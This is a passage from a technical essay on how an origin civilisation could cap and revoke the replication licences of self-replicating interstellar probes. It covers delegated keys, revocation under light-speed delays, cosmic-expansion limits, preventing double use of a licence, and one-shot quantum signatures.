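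The probes can enforce the total without comparing records if each carries a family ceiling, which is the greatest number of descendants it may ever have. When a probe with a ceiling of 100,000 makes ten copies, its verifier subtracts ten and divides the remaining 99,990 among them, giving each copy a ceiling of 9,999. Every copy still needs its own licence, and only the root key can raise a ceiling. If each regional key works only for one family, someone who steals it can never license more copies than the family's remaining ceiling allows, as long as the verifiers work correctly.

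Under this method, a family that dies out leaves its share of the budget unused. A family can also reach its ceiling early. At ten copies per parent, a family limited to 100,000 descendants would reach that number in about five generations, or 55,000 years at Barlow's pace. The origin would have to use the root key to sign an increase for any family it wanted to continue.

Each region could divide its share among ten district signers, and each district among ten local signers. If every key has a 1% chance of theft while the budget lasts, and the thefts are independent, the risks are:

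| Type of key | Number of keys | Most copies one thief could license | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 10 | 100,000 | 10% |
| District | 100 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Local | 1,000 | 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

The average loss is 10,000 copies in every row. Dividing the budget makes the worst theft smaller but makes some theft almost certain. This is probably worthwhile for an origin that fears a runaway more than a small overrun, but only if the regional keys become safer as the local signers take over the daily work. Otherwise, the lower levels only add risk. The regional holders could keep their keys offline except when appointing a signer.

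Releasing the budget in instalments would further reduce the largest possible loss. If the root key raised each region's ceiling by 10,000 copies at a time, a thief could use only what remained of the current instalment, and the origin could check the region's accounts before sending more. At 10,000 light-years, the accounts take 10,000 years to reach the origin and the next instalment takes another 10,000 to arrive, so each instalment has to cover nearly two replication cycles.

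### One signer or several

The simplest delegated signer is the parent colony, which already receives reports from its offspring in Barlow's scheme. Alternatively, several neighbouring systems could have to approve each licence. Barlow expects nearby colonies to be 10 to 100 light-years apart, so joint approval would take 20 to 200 years. For a probe 10,000 light-years from the origin, the choices compare like this:

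| Who approves the licence | Wait after the probe asks | What a thief needs to license new copies |
|---|---|---|
| The origin | 20,000 years | The origin's licensing key |
| The parent colony | 200 years | One colony's key |
| Any three of five neighbouring systems | 20 to 200 years | Three colonies' keys |
| The origin in advance, then the parent colony | 200 years | Both the origin's key and the colony's |

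Waiting 200 years for joint approval adds less than 2% to Barlow's 11,000-year cycle, so it delays a slow expedition very little. At half the speed of light, the cycle is only 1,200 years, and the same wait adds 17%.

Burleigh and colleagues also divide authority. In their example, there are eight key agents, and a spacecraft needs data from at least five. The agents must agree on every list of keys before publishing it, so they have to be less than one light-second apart. Colonies 100 light-years apart are separated by about three billion times that distance. Yasmin and colleagues suggest threshold signatures for satellites, with agreement methods that tolerate delays. For probes, having each colony sign the licence separately would be simpler. The regional certificate would list five public keys, and the verifier would require valid signatures from any three. This needs only one exchange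 of messages and works with hash-based signatures. Sending three of the 29,792-byte SLH-DSA signatures would still take only about 12 minutes.

If each colony has an independent 1% chance of losing its key to a thief in 1,000 years, the chance that three of the five lose theirs is about one in 100,000. But the colonies descend from the same design and may share its flaws. If one theft in ten exploits a flaw that exposes all five keys, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. That is a tenth of the risk of relying on a single colony, but about 100 times the risk if thefts were independent. Using different hardware designs in neighbouring colonies would help, though the origin would then have to approve several blueprints.

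The last arrangement in the table combines the origin's authority with recent local information. The origin signs licences in advance, and the parent colony must add its approval after examining the survey. As with any stock of pre-signed licences, a thief at the colony could release only those that already exist. To license a probe that doesn't exist yet, the origin can name probes by descent, so that 17.2.5 is the fifth copy of the second copy of probe 17.

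For slow probes, advance licences from the origin look like the best choice beyond about 5,000 light-years, because the origin's plans would be only a few generations old across much of the galaxy. For fast probes, more of these licences would specify the wrong star or an obsolete blueprint. The origin would therefore have to let the colonies write more of the licences themselves, and joint approval would then be safer than a single signer.

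### When a probe copies its signing key

A signing key on a probe carries a risk that a key in a vault at home does not, because the probe copies itself. Von Neumann's copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, so if the blueprint includes the signing key, every descendant will have the key too. At ten copies per parent, 111,111 machines would hold the same key after five generations. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of having its key stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be more than 10%.

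The blueprint hash gives some protection against a parent passing the colony's signing key to a copy. The origin approves the blueprint before the colony has created its key, so adding the key would change the hash and the verifier would refuse to build. But the hash doesn't cover data that a parent loads into a finished copy or sends to it by radio. To keep a parent from sharing the key in these ways, the key should stay inside a sealed module that signs licences without ever revealing the key. Yasmin and colleagues recommend such secure hardware for satellites.

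A copy that needs to sign licences should create its own key pair and have an existing signer certify the public key. Each new certificate should use up one level of the permitted depth. However, under Cooper's internet standard, a certificate that an organisation issues to itself when changing its keys doesn't count towards the path-length limit. If a copy had the same name as its parent, the certificate its parent signed for it would look self-issued, so a line of probes could pass on signing authority forever. Naming probes by descent prevents this, because no copy shares its parent's name.

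Programmers can easily mishandle this exception. Google's BoringSSL, the encryption library in Chrome and Android, ignored path-length limits inside self-issued certificates until the error was fixed. A probe's verifier could avoid the problem by banning self-issued certificates and counting every link. It should also reject any licence signed with the probe's own key, since the probe could otherwise approve its own replication.

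A colony that manufactures its own sealed module could still make one that leaks the key. The origin could instead make the modules, certify their keys and send them out on Barlow's data-carrying probes. At 10% of the speed of light, a module would travel 10,000 light-years in 100,000 years, while the frontier would take about 1.1 million years to advance that far. Colonies could then add signers only with modules from the origin, but they would wait a long time to replace a broken one.

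Few probes would need a signing module. Barlow's end nodes send out no probes, and his reduced probes cannot reproduce. In the million-copy budget, 1,000 local signers would be enough, about one per 1,000 probes. The other probes would carry only public keys, which they could copy freely.

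## Revoking stolen keys when messages take centuries

If a thief extracts a signing key from a colony's sealed module, no verifier can distinguish the thief's licences from the colony's. The remedy is a revocation, a signed order to verifiers to stop accepting the key. It cannot be sent until someone notices the theft, and it can travel no faster than light.

### One theft from start to finish

Suppose a colony 500 light-years from Earth holds a key that can sign licences for copies up to 200 light-years away. Each probe that receives a licence sends the colony an acknowledgement. A thief copies the key and forges a licence for a probe 60 light-years beyond the colony. Construction takes 1,000 years, as in Barlow's scheme.

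| Years after the theft | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The thief sends a forged licence for two copies |
| 70 | The probe receives the licence and starts building |
| 130 | The acknowledgement reaches the colony, which has no record of the licence |
| 630 | The colony's report reaches Earth |
| 640 | Earth signs and sends a revocation |
| 1,070 | Two unauthorised copies leave |
| 1,140 | The revocation reaches the colony |
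| 1,200 | The revocation reaches the probe |
| 1,340 | The revocation reaches the farthest verifiers that accept the key |

The revocation reaches the probe 130 years too late, and nearly all of the delay comes from consulting Earth. If the colony could revoke its own key, the revocation would arrive in year 190, with 880 years of construction left, and the verifier would then block further work.

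No physical law limits how long a stolen key can go undetected. A thief who intercepted the acknowledgements could hide the theft indefinitely, so probes should also send acknowledgements to neighbouring colonies.

Smailes and colleagues simulated a similar theft in their network linking Earth, the Moon and Mars. With local authorities, a revocation took up to 24 minutes to protect every machine, mostly because of the distance between planets. When an attacker jammed the links between planets so half the messages failed, the worst case rose to about 108 minutes. A revocation that started on a different planet from the attacker often reached the target before the attacker's latest messages did.

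The relays also discarded messages signed with revoked keys. Under the same jamming, this cut the average time to protect a planet from 63 minutes to 11 in one version of the system. Colonies that pass licences along could also discard any signed with revoked keys, though a thief with a powerful transmitter could bypass the colonies.

In Barlow's slow expedition, the two unauthorised copies would probably never replicate. They need 10,000 years to cross 100 light-years, and the revocation reaches their destination long before they do. Nearby colonies can store it and repeat it when the copies arrive. The thief may have loaded the copies with more forged licences, but these are useless once the copies' verifiers have the revocation.

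Revoking a key can also cancel genuine licences. The colony may have signed hundreds before the theft, and their dates can't prove they are genuine because the thief can backdate a forgery. Earth could issue the revocation with the root of a hash tree containing the genuine licences, and probes would keep accepting any licence that came with a valid path to that root. Copies that already exist are a harder problem. Nobody can undo a probe's launch, and Smailes and colleagues left open which past actions an operator could safely undo after a revocation.

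### When a revocation catches the frontier

Suppose the first probes leave the origin in year 0 and the frontier moves outward at an average speed v, including stops to build. In year t, the frontier is at a distance vt. A revocation that leaves the origin in year T has travelled c(t − T), where c is the speed of light. The two distances are equal when

t = T / (1 − v/c).

The table shows the results for a revocation sent in year 1,000. The last two columns show how many generations of copies the probes at the frontier could make before the message reaches them.

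| Average frontier speed, as a share of light speed | Year the revocation arrives | Years in transit | Generations, 11,000-year cycle | Generations, 10-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9 | 9,900 |

Some of these combinations are unrealistic. The average hop is the speed multiplied by the cycle. For the slow frontier with the long cycle, that is 110 light-years, close to Barlow's plan. At half the speed of light, a 10-year cycle gives hops of five light-years, about the distance to the nearest stars. At 1% of light speed, the same cycle gives hops of only a tenth of a light-year, so those copies would have to stay within one planetary system.

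After a hundred generations, revoking the key would be almost irrelevant. If each probe made two copies, one line would by then have grown to about 10³⁰ probes, far more than the number of stars in the galaxy. The thief's probes would therefore run out of stars to visit long before the order reached them. The thief wouldn't need to stay in contact with them, because licences can name probes by descent. In an afternoon, the thief could use the stolen key to sign licences for many future generations, and each copy could carry the licences for its own descendants.

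The delay is longer if the theft happens at the frontier, because the news first has to travel back to the origin. If a key is stolen there in year 1,000 and the frontier moves at half the speed of light, the news reaches the origin in year 1,500 and the revocation catches the frontier in year 3,000. At 99% of light speed, those dates become years 1,990 and 199,000. At 1%, they become years 1,010 and about 1,020.

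### Lists, expiry and proof of contact

The origin can keep a signed list of cancelled keys and send each update to every probe. This takes little data, and a verifier can keep using its latest list indefinitely. But a verifier accepts any key that isn't on its list, so an attacker can keep a stolen key working by blocking the list that cancels it. Numbering the lists stops an attacker from replacing a new list with an old one, but a probe that has just arrived may have no record of which number is current.

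Alternatively, a key can expire unless the origin keeps renewing it, so the origin can cancel a stolen key by no longer renewing it. Suppose the origin sends a renewal every R years to a colony D light-years away. Each renewal has to stay valid for D + R years after the origin signs it, which is when the next one arrives. If a thief steals the key in year 0, the news reaches the origin in year D, and the last renewal expires by year 2D + R. A revocation would arrive in year 2D. At 500 light-years with renewals every century, expiry takes up to 1,100 years instead of 1,000, but jamming can't prevent it.

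The strictest method requires proof of recent contact. Before using a licence, the verifier sends a fresh random number to a higher authority. It starts construction only after receiving a signed reply that contains the same number and confirms that the licensing key is still good. The verifier rejects replayed replies because they contain the wrong number. This method adds a full round trip before each licence can be used, which takes 1,000 years if the authority is on Earth and 120 if it is at a colony 60 light-years away. The reply is also out of date by the time it arrives, so it may not reflect a recent theft.

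| Method | If an attacker blocks messages | If the probe's clock is 200 years slow | If an attacker replays an old message |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of revoked keys | The stolen key keeps working | No effect, if the lists are numbered | An old list can fool a probe that has not seen a newer one |
| Expiry unless renewed | The key expires and replication stops | The stolen key works for 200 extra years | No effect, if the clock is right |
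| Proof of recent contact | Replication stops | Little effect, since the verifier checks a random number | The verifier rejects the reply |

The methods work well together because each verifier can require all of them. Expiry sets a limit that no attacker can block, and revocation lists can stop a thief sooner when messages get through. Proof of contact is most useful just after a probe arrives, when it may have missed 10,000 years of lists. Waiting 1,000 years for that proof would add about 9% to Barlow's cycle. A probe on a 10-year cycle could not wait that long, so the origin would have to rely on a nearby authority.

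### Keeping the date

Ordinary drift in a probe's clock is a minor problem. A clock that gains or loses one second in a million would be off by about four days after a 10,000-year flight. The dangerous failures are those in which the clock stops, restarts from zero or accepts the time from an attacker.

A sealed radioactive sample can serve as a backup clock that needs no power. Half of any sample of carbon-14 decays in about 5,730 years, so about 30% remains after 10,000 years. Measuring the remaining amount to within 1% gives the sample's age to within about 83 years. The probe could also estimate elapsed time by observing pulsars, spinning remnants of stars whose rotation slows at measurable rates.

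Fast probes must correct for relativity when checking whether a key has expired. At half the speed of light, a probe's clock advances only 866 years for every 1,000 at home. If a key is valid for 1,000 years of home time, a verifier that counted those years on its own clock in flight would accept the key for about 155 home years too long.

Signed messages can also correct a slow clock. When a verifier receives a message dated year 5,000, the current year must be at least 5,000 plus the travel time. If its clock shows an earlier date, the verifier should move it forward. Only messages signed with the root key should be able to change the clock. Otherwise, someone with a stolen local key could send a message dated a million years ahead and make every key expire at once.

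### How revocation has worked on the web

For years, web browsers could use a service called OCSP to ask the issuer whether a website's certificate was still valid. But according to Let's Encrypt's *Replacing OCSP with CRLs*, most OCSP software "fails open", meaning it continues with the connection if it gets no answer. An attacker who can impersonate a website may also be able to block the answer.

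Sites could opt into a stricter system that required them to supply recent proof from the issuer that their certificate was good. Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that it never became popular because sites did not want their availability to depend on a server they didn't control.

In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set the rules, voted to make OCSP optional and lists of revoked certificates mandatory, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. It made the change mainly to protect people's privacy, according to its post *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025).

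The forum has also decided to rely more on expiry. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which passed with no votes against, cuts the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, 100 on 15 March 2027 and 47 on 15 March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July that the limits were falling on schedule.

The ballot's main argument, that expiry is more reliable than revocation, also applies to probes. Revocation works only if several parties act, and issuers don't always revoke bad certificates on time, even though the rules sometimes require it within 24 hours. Browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The forum still sees revocation as a useful addition, since without it a certificate stolen on its first day could work for more than six weeks.

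Probes cannot use the web's short certificate lifetimes. A message crosses the internet and back in a fraction of a second, so even a 47-day lifetime leaves time for millions of renewal attempts, but a probe's keys have to allow for centuries of travel. The main objection to strict checking on the web is that a shop loses customers if its website is down for an hour. This objection is much weaker for a probe, because a slow expedition loses little by waiting.

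### When a thief controls revocation

Keys that can revoke other keys are also worth stealing. Verifiers obey a valid revocation as soon as they receive it, so a thief with a key that could cancel every other key could halt the whole expansion. The order would eventually reach every probe in the galaxy, since none can outrun light.

The harm from a false revocation depends on whether a higher key survives. If a thief revokes the key of the colony 500 light-years away, the colony can report it and Earth can certify a new key, which takes a little over 1,000 years. But if the thief still has a working revocation key, they may revoke each new key too, so Earth also has to cancel the revocation key. A false revocation of the root key is much worse, because no ordinary key ranks above it. Earth would need a separate recovery key, such as the dormant key that guards against a broken algorithm.

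A key should be able to revoke only itself and the keys below it. A thief who revokes a stolen key then only loses the use of it. A colony can sign the revocation order when it creates the key and leave copies with its neighbours. People who use the encryption program PGP have long prepared revocations in advance in case they lose their keys. A neighbour that detected a theft could then release the order without waiting for the colony or Earth. To prevent one dishonest neighbour from shutting down the colony, verifiers could require approval from three out of five neighbours.

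The origin might also require fewer signers for stop orders than for licences. In the earlier example of nine key holders, a separate revocation key that any three could use would be about 60 times as likely to be stolen as a licensing key that needs five, but the holders would almost never lose the ability to stop a runaway. This is a reasonable trade if a false stop delays the probes by centuries and a runaway is permanent, but the lower threshold should apply only to orders that a higher key can reverse.

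### Contradictory orders

After a theft, the thief and the rightful holder can both sign messages with the same key, so one message might revoke the key while another declares it safe. Verifiers can resolve this conflict by treating every revocation as final. Every verifier that receives both messages will then reject the key, whichever arrives first.

Orders that name a replacement key are harder to reconcile. Suppose the thief and the rightful holder are 300 light-years apart, and each announces a different replacement at the same time. If verifiers trust whichever message arrives first, those nearer the thief will accept the thief's key and the rest will accept the rightful holder's. If the thief sends the order more than 300 years earlier, every verifier will receive it first. Accepting the message with the latest date or the highest serial number is no better, since both signers can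 write any date or number they like.

A delegated key should be able to cancel itself, but only the key above it should choose its successor. This rule doesn't help with the root key, which has to sign its own handover. The internet's 30-day wait before trusting a new root key suggests a partial solution. If a thief sends a false handover to a nearby probe that is D light-years from the origin, the news takes D years to reach the origin and the objection takes another D years to reach the probe. The probe would have to wait more than 2D years before trusting the new key, which is more than 20,000 years at a distance of 10,000 light-years.

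If two different successors appear during the wait, the verifier should reject both and stop replication until it receives an order signed with the recovery key. The thief can force this outcome at any time, so stealing the root key is enough to halt the expedition, even if the thief never licenses a copy.

### Galaxies that no signal can reach

Within one galaxy, a revocation always arrives eventually if nobody blocks it, but the expansion of space may prevent it from ever reaching probes sent to distant galaxies. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a recent paper by the astronomer David Kipping, who calculated how self-replicating probes might spread between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light. An origin that launched such probes would face this limit.

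Galaxies not bound together by gravity are moving apart, and in the standard model of cosmology this expansion is speeding up. A signal to a distant galaxy therefore has to cross space that keeps growing ahead of it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that a signal leaving Earth now could reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light-years. Each year, this limit shrinks by about one light-year and about three galaxies pass beyond it. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already outside it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

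Ord's figures imply that a probe travelling at a constant fraction f of light speed can reach a galaxy only if it is less than 16.5 × f billion light-years away. For Earth to answer a report of theft, there must also be time for the report and the revocation to travel, so the galaxy's distance D, in billions of light-years, must satisfy D × (1/f + 2) < 16.5. The table assumes that the probe leaves now and reports a theft as soon as it arrives.

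| Probe speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest galaxy the probe can reach | Farthest galaxy where Earth's reply can arrive | Share of reachable galaxies where a reply can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 billion light-years | 1.4 billion light-years | 58% |
| 50% | 8.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion light-years | 13% |
| 99% | 16.3 billion light-years | 5.5 billion light-years | 4% |

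Faster probes reach more galaxies, but Earth could never respond to a key theft in most of those galaxies. The practical limits are probably tighter, because the expansion of the universe also stretches and weakens the signal. Only the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and about 50 galaxies bound to it by gravity, will stay within reach permanently. Ord estimates that everything else will be out of reach in about 150 billion years.

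These distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, which recent observations have put in some doubt. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) found a mild-to-moderate preference for dark energy that changes over time, but the evidence was well short of ruling out the standard model. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found stronger signs that dark energy is decaying, and one of their models favours a future in which the universe might eventually collapse. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Ord notes that modest changes in dark energy would leave a similar limit, but if the expansion stopped accelerating, signals could eventually reach any galaxy.

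If there is a distance beyond which messages from Earth can never arrive, a probe past it can follow only the rules it carried from home. A family ceiling would still cap the number of its descendants, and a stock of pre-signed licences would still run out. Keys that need renewal from Earth would stop working without any order, because the renewals would arrive farther and farther apart and then cease. A verifier that relied on lists of revoked keys would go on accepting a stolen key forever. Giving the probe its own root key would let replication continue, but no one on Earth could ever overrule someone who stole it. Even if there is no such limit, a revocation would still take billions of years to arrive, so the makers would need the same built-in restrictions.

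## Preventing one licence from being used twice

Revocation deals with licences that a thief has signed, but a genuine licence can also lead to too many probes. A licence is data, so anyone who stores or relays it can duplicate it, and every duplicate carries the same valid signature. If ten probes each accept the same licence for two copies, they will build 20 copies instead of two, even though each verifier followed its rules.

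### Two verifiers ten light-years apart

Suppose Earth signs a licence for two copies but doesn't name a parent. Probe 17 at Tau Ceti accepts it in year 1284. Probe 18, ten light-years away, accepts a duplicate of the licence in the same year. Each probe's verifier announces that it has used the licence, and the announcements reach the other probe in 1294. No earlier warning is possible, because nothing travels faster than light. A rule that the first user wins would not resolve the conflict, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events came first when the events are too far apart for light to pass between them.

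Kent (2018), in *S-money*, describes the same weakness in digital money. A customer with agents in several places can present copies of one token at all of them, and none of the bank's agents can learn of the other copies in time. The bank discovers the fraud later, when it may be hard to reverse. Each of the bank's agents can instead check with all the others before paying, but this takes about twice as long as light needs to cross the network. For a network of probes 20,000 light-years across, that is about 40,000 years, or more than three of Barlow's replication cycles. A blockchain has the same problem, since its record keepers also have to exchange messages to agree.

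A verifier can spend much of this delay building the copies. It could announce that it has accepted a licence, start construction, and hold back the finished copies until any conflicting announcement has had time to arrive. If two verifiers are D light-years apart, the wait is up to 2D years, because the second verifier might accept the licence just before the first announcement reaches it. With Barlow's construction time of 1,000 years, the verifier would therefore learn of any reuse within 500 light-years before the copies left. With a construction time of 10 years, the limit is five light-years. An attacker could still hide reuse by jamming the announcements. Requiring a reply from every verifier would prevent this, but then one dead probe could block all the others.

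### Tying a licence to one parent and one star

The remedy that assumes the least requires only that each verifier have a unique number and keep a reliable local record. In the earlier example, licence 4 lets probe 17 build two copies at Tau Ceti and send them to Beta Hydri. Probe 18 rejects a duplicate of the licence because its own number is not 17. Only probe 17's verifier could therefore accept the licence twice, and it can prevent this by checking its local record, without information from elsewhere.

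Someone might build a second machine numbered 17. Each verifier carries its assigned star in permanent memory, so a duplicate of probe 17's verifier would reject every licence anywhere but Tau Ceti. Two verifiers at Tau Ceti are close enough to compare records. Light crosses a region 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance in about 14 hours, so a full exchange takes little more than a day. Verifiers in one planetary system could therefore share a ledger, which would be impractical across the galaxy.

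Kent describes a more flexible version called fixed path money. The holder tells the bank's local agent where the token should be valid next. That agent notifies the agent at the next location, who accepts the token only with this confirmation. If probe 17 found no usable rock at Tau Ceti, its verifier could similarly mark licence 4 as spent and sign a transfer to probe 18. The transfer would take ten years to arrive. This prevents reuse only if probe 17's verifier never signs two transfers of licence 4, and every verifier needs a signing key.

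### Counters that a probe can reset

A local record of used licences works only if nobody can restore an earlier version of it. Someone could copy the memory of probe 17's verifier in year 1283, before licence 4 arrived, restore it after construction and use the licence again. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge demonstrated a similar attack on an iPhone 5c. He removed its memory chip, copied the contents and restored them after every few wrong guesses at the passcode, so the phone never reached its limit on failed attempts.

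The verifier could permanently burn out a tiny fuse each time it starts a copy, and refuse to start another once no fuses are left. Restoring old data would not repair the fuses, but a probe that can build a new verifier can give it intact ones. If probe 17 duplicated its whole verifier before licence 4 arrived, both verifiers could accept the licence and permit four copies between them. Ten duplicates could permit 20.

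A verifier could also take its identity from a physically unclonable function, an object whose random fine structure gives it a characteristic response to each test. Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Practical quantum tokens* that the security of such an object depends on the attacker not knowing its structure. The object would stop most thieves, but not an assembler that could scan it and rebuild it in enough detail.

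### Exposing the offender afterwards

Tying a licence to one parent causes a problem when the parent fails. If probe 17 stops transmitting, Earth can license probe 18 instead, but probe 17 may only have lost its transmitter. The two probes would then build four copies between them. If Earth waited until licence 4 expired in year 1350, probe 17 could no longer start building, but it might already have started without Earth hearing about it. An origin that expected to lose many probes might prefer a bearer licence, which any surviving probe could use but which must work only once. Offline electronic cash has the same single-use requirement.

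In 1988 David Chaum, who had earlier designed the key vaults, presented a form of cash that shops could accept without contacting the bank. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, keep an honest customer anonymous but expose anyone who spends a coin twice. Finney explains in *Detecting Double Spending* that the customer opens the account under her own name, so the bank can connect an account number to a person. Applied to a licence, the method works like this:

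1. The probe splits its identity into two halves, many times over. The number 17 is 10001 in binary. The probe picks a random first half, say 01100. The second half has a 1 wherever the first half differs from 10001, which gives 11101. Each half alone fits every possible identity, but together they give 17.
2. The probe hides each pair of halves in a separate mathematical envelope and sends the envelopes to the origin. The origin opens a random half of them to check that they contain the right identity, then signs the others unopened.
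3. When the probe uses the licence, the verifier sends a random string of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each remaining pair. The probe has to reveal the first half of a pair for a 0 and the second half for a 1.
4. The verifier reports the answers to the origin. If another verifier accepts the same licence, its random string almost certainly differs somewhere. At that position the origin receives both halves and can work out the identity.

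With 40 pairs, the chance that two random strings match is about one in a trillion. But the second verifier could collude with the probe and submit a copy of the first verifier's report. Chaum and colleagues' electronic cash scheme prevents this by giving each shop a fixed string that differs from every other shop's in many places. The bank must keep a record of every spent coin. In one version, reusing a coin also reveals a number that lets shops recognize and refuse the offender's other coins.

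On Earth, exposure deters people because the bank can take them to court. It cannot deter a faulty probe, and Kent notes that a saboteur may not care about being caught. Exposure is useful to an origin mainly because it shows which family of probes to stop licensing. The report and the order to stop take as long as any revocation, so at 10,000 light-years the extra copies may have copied themselves before the order arrives.

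Reusing one licence does limited damage, because every extra copy needs a new licence before it can replicate, but the damage becomes serious if reuse is routine. A single probe would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation if every parent used a two-copy licence once, and about a million if every parent used its licence twice. Offline cash also assumes that the shop and the customer are separate, while a probe carries its own verifier and might block the verifier's reports.

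### Keys that can sign only once

The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics shows that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, so even a perfect constructor could not duplicate a licence that depended on one.

In a paper published in 1983, the physicist Stephen Wiesner used this idea to design banknotes that nobody could forge. Each note contains a series of photons, and the bank keeps a secret list of their polarizations, each in one of four directions. A forger who measures a photon at the wrong angle changes it. Even the best forger has only a 3/4 chance of turning one photon into two that both pass the bank's test, so the chance of copying a 100-photon note is about one in three trillion. However, checking a note requires the secret list, so a probe's verifier would have to carry it, and anyone who extracted it could make more notes.

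One-shot signatures remove the need for a secret list. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) defines them as signatures whose secret key can sign only one message and then self-destructs. An ordinary key cannot be limited this way because its holder can copy it before signing.

The method starts with a hash function that gives many inputs the same hash. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of all possible inputs, computes their hashes together and measures only the hash. This leaves a superposition of just the inputs that have that hash. The hash is the public key, and the remaining superposition is the secret key.

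For example, suppose the inputs 0010, 0111, 1001 and 1100 all have the measured hash. To sign the message "1", the holder steers the quantum state towards the inputs that begin with 1 and measures it. The measurement might give 1001, which is the signature. Anyone can check it by hashing 1001 and comparing the hash with the public key. The measurement destroys the rest of the combination, so the holder can't go back and sign "0". Signing both messages would require two inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible to find for a real function. Ordinary hash functions probably don't allow the steering step, so the scheme needs a specially designed one.

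In an earlier design, called tokenized signatures, the authority prepares the quantum state and gives it to the signer. With one-shot signatures the signer can make it, as the review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) explains, because even the maker of a key cannot use it twice. Earth would therefore need no quantum equipment and would not have to send a fragile state across 12 light-years. Licence 4 would work like this:

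1. Probe 17 makes a one-shot key and sends the public half to Earth with its request.
2. Earth includes that public key in the licence and signs the licence in the ordinary way.
3. The verifier gives the probe a fresh random number. The probe uses the one-shot key to sign a construction order containing that number.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and permits construction.

The random number is essential because the finished signature is ordinary data, which the probe could also show to a duplicate verifier. The duplicate would have chosen a different number, so it would reject the signature, and the key could not sign again. According to *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026), the known schemes also prevent anyone from making two different signatures on the same message, but not from copying one signature.

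Amos and colleagues also describe budget signatures, which suit a licence for two copies. The licensed key has a budget of two and is used up when it signs the public halves of two new keys, each with a budget of one. Probe 17 can then start its copies at different times, using one key for each. The verifier rejects any pair of keys whose budgets add up to more than two.

No one could build a secure one-shot signature scheme in 2026. The original security proof contained a fatal error. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, gave the first proof from widely studied assumptions. One of these assumptions is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation here roughly means scrambling a program so that people can run it without learning its secrets. Researchers don't yet know whether one-shot signatures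 can work without it.

Later work made the keys much smaller. In *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025), Huang and Vaikuntanathan reported that keys in the earlier scheme needed on the order of λ¹² quantum bits, where λ is the security level. Keys in their own scheme need on the order of λ² in an idealized setting. For λ = 128, ignoring constants, the key shrinks from about 2 × 10²⁵ quantum bits to about 16,000.

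*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents complete circuits for signing a one-bit message. At low security levels, these need 206 to 2,438 error-corrected quantum bits. But the circuits leave out the obfuscation, which still requires far too much computation, and without it an attacker could read the hidden secret and forge signatures. The researchers also found that an attacker could get two copies of the same key by feeding linked inputs into two runs of their simplified scheme. They suggested a repair but have not proved that it works.

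### Keeping a quantum key alive

Probe 17's key must survive the 34 years between the probe's request and Earth's reply, but not the flight, because the probe can make the key after it reaches Tau Ceti. If the probe waited to make the key until the licence arrived, it would have to authenticate the new key with an ordinary one, which it could also use to authenticate a second new key.

Kukharchyk and colleagues call quantum memory an unsolved challenge for tokens of this kind. They cite a record of 18 hours for preserving a quantum state in the nuclei of a crystal, and 34 years is about 17,000 times as long. Storing a state that arrives as light is harder. *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (Sa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives records of about 53 minutes for ordinary light pulses and 27.6 seconds for pulses as faint as a single photon. After these times,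 the stored signal has fallen to about 37% of its original strength. In the crystal used for both records, even the basic arrangement of the nuclear spins lasts only about 23 days at 2 K.

One-shot signatures can work even if the probe's memory can't hold a key for long. The probe can make a new key every hour and use the old key to sign the new public key. Amos and colleagues use this kind of chain to build what they call ordered signatures, and Shmueli and Zhandry list shorter storage times among the advantages of one-shot signatures. When licence 4 arrives, the verifier follows the chain from the public key that Earth signed to the probe's current key. No one can split the chain in two, because each key can sign only one successor.

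Hourly renewal over 34 years takes about 300,000 steps. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the probe would have about a 26% chance of losing its licence before it could use it. If Earth signed the licence before a 10,000-year flight, renewal would take about 88 million steps, and keeping the total risk below 1% would require a failure rate below about one in nine billion per step. A power failure longer than the memory's lifetime would also destroy the key. Renewal might therefore avoid the need for a quantum state that lasts for millennia, but it would require a quantum computer that runs for millennia without a long interruption.

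### Choosing a star without storing a quantum state

Kent's S-money prevents double spending without long-term quantum storage. The bank and the customer each have agents at every place where the customer might spend the token. At agreed places and times, the customer's agents make statements that limit where the token can be valid, and the bank's agents pass these statements on. A bank agent accepts the token only if the statements it has received rule out every other place where the token could be spent at the same time.

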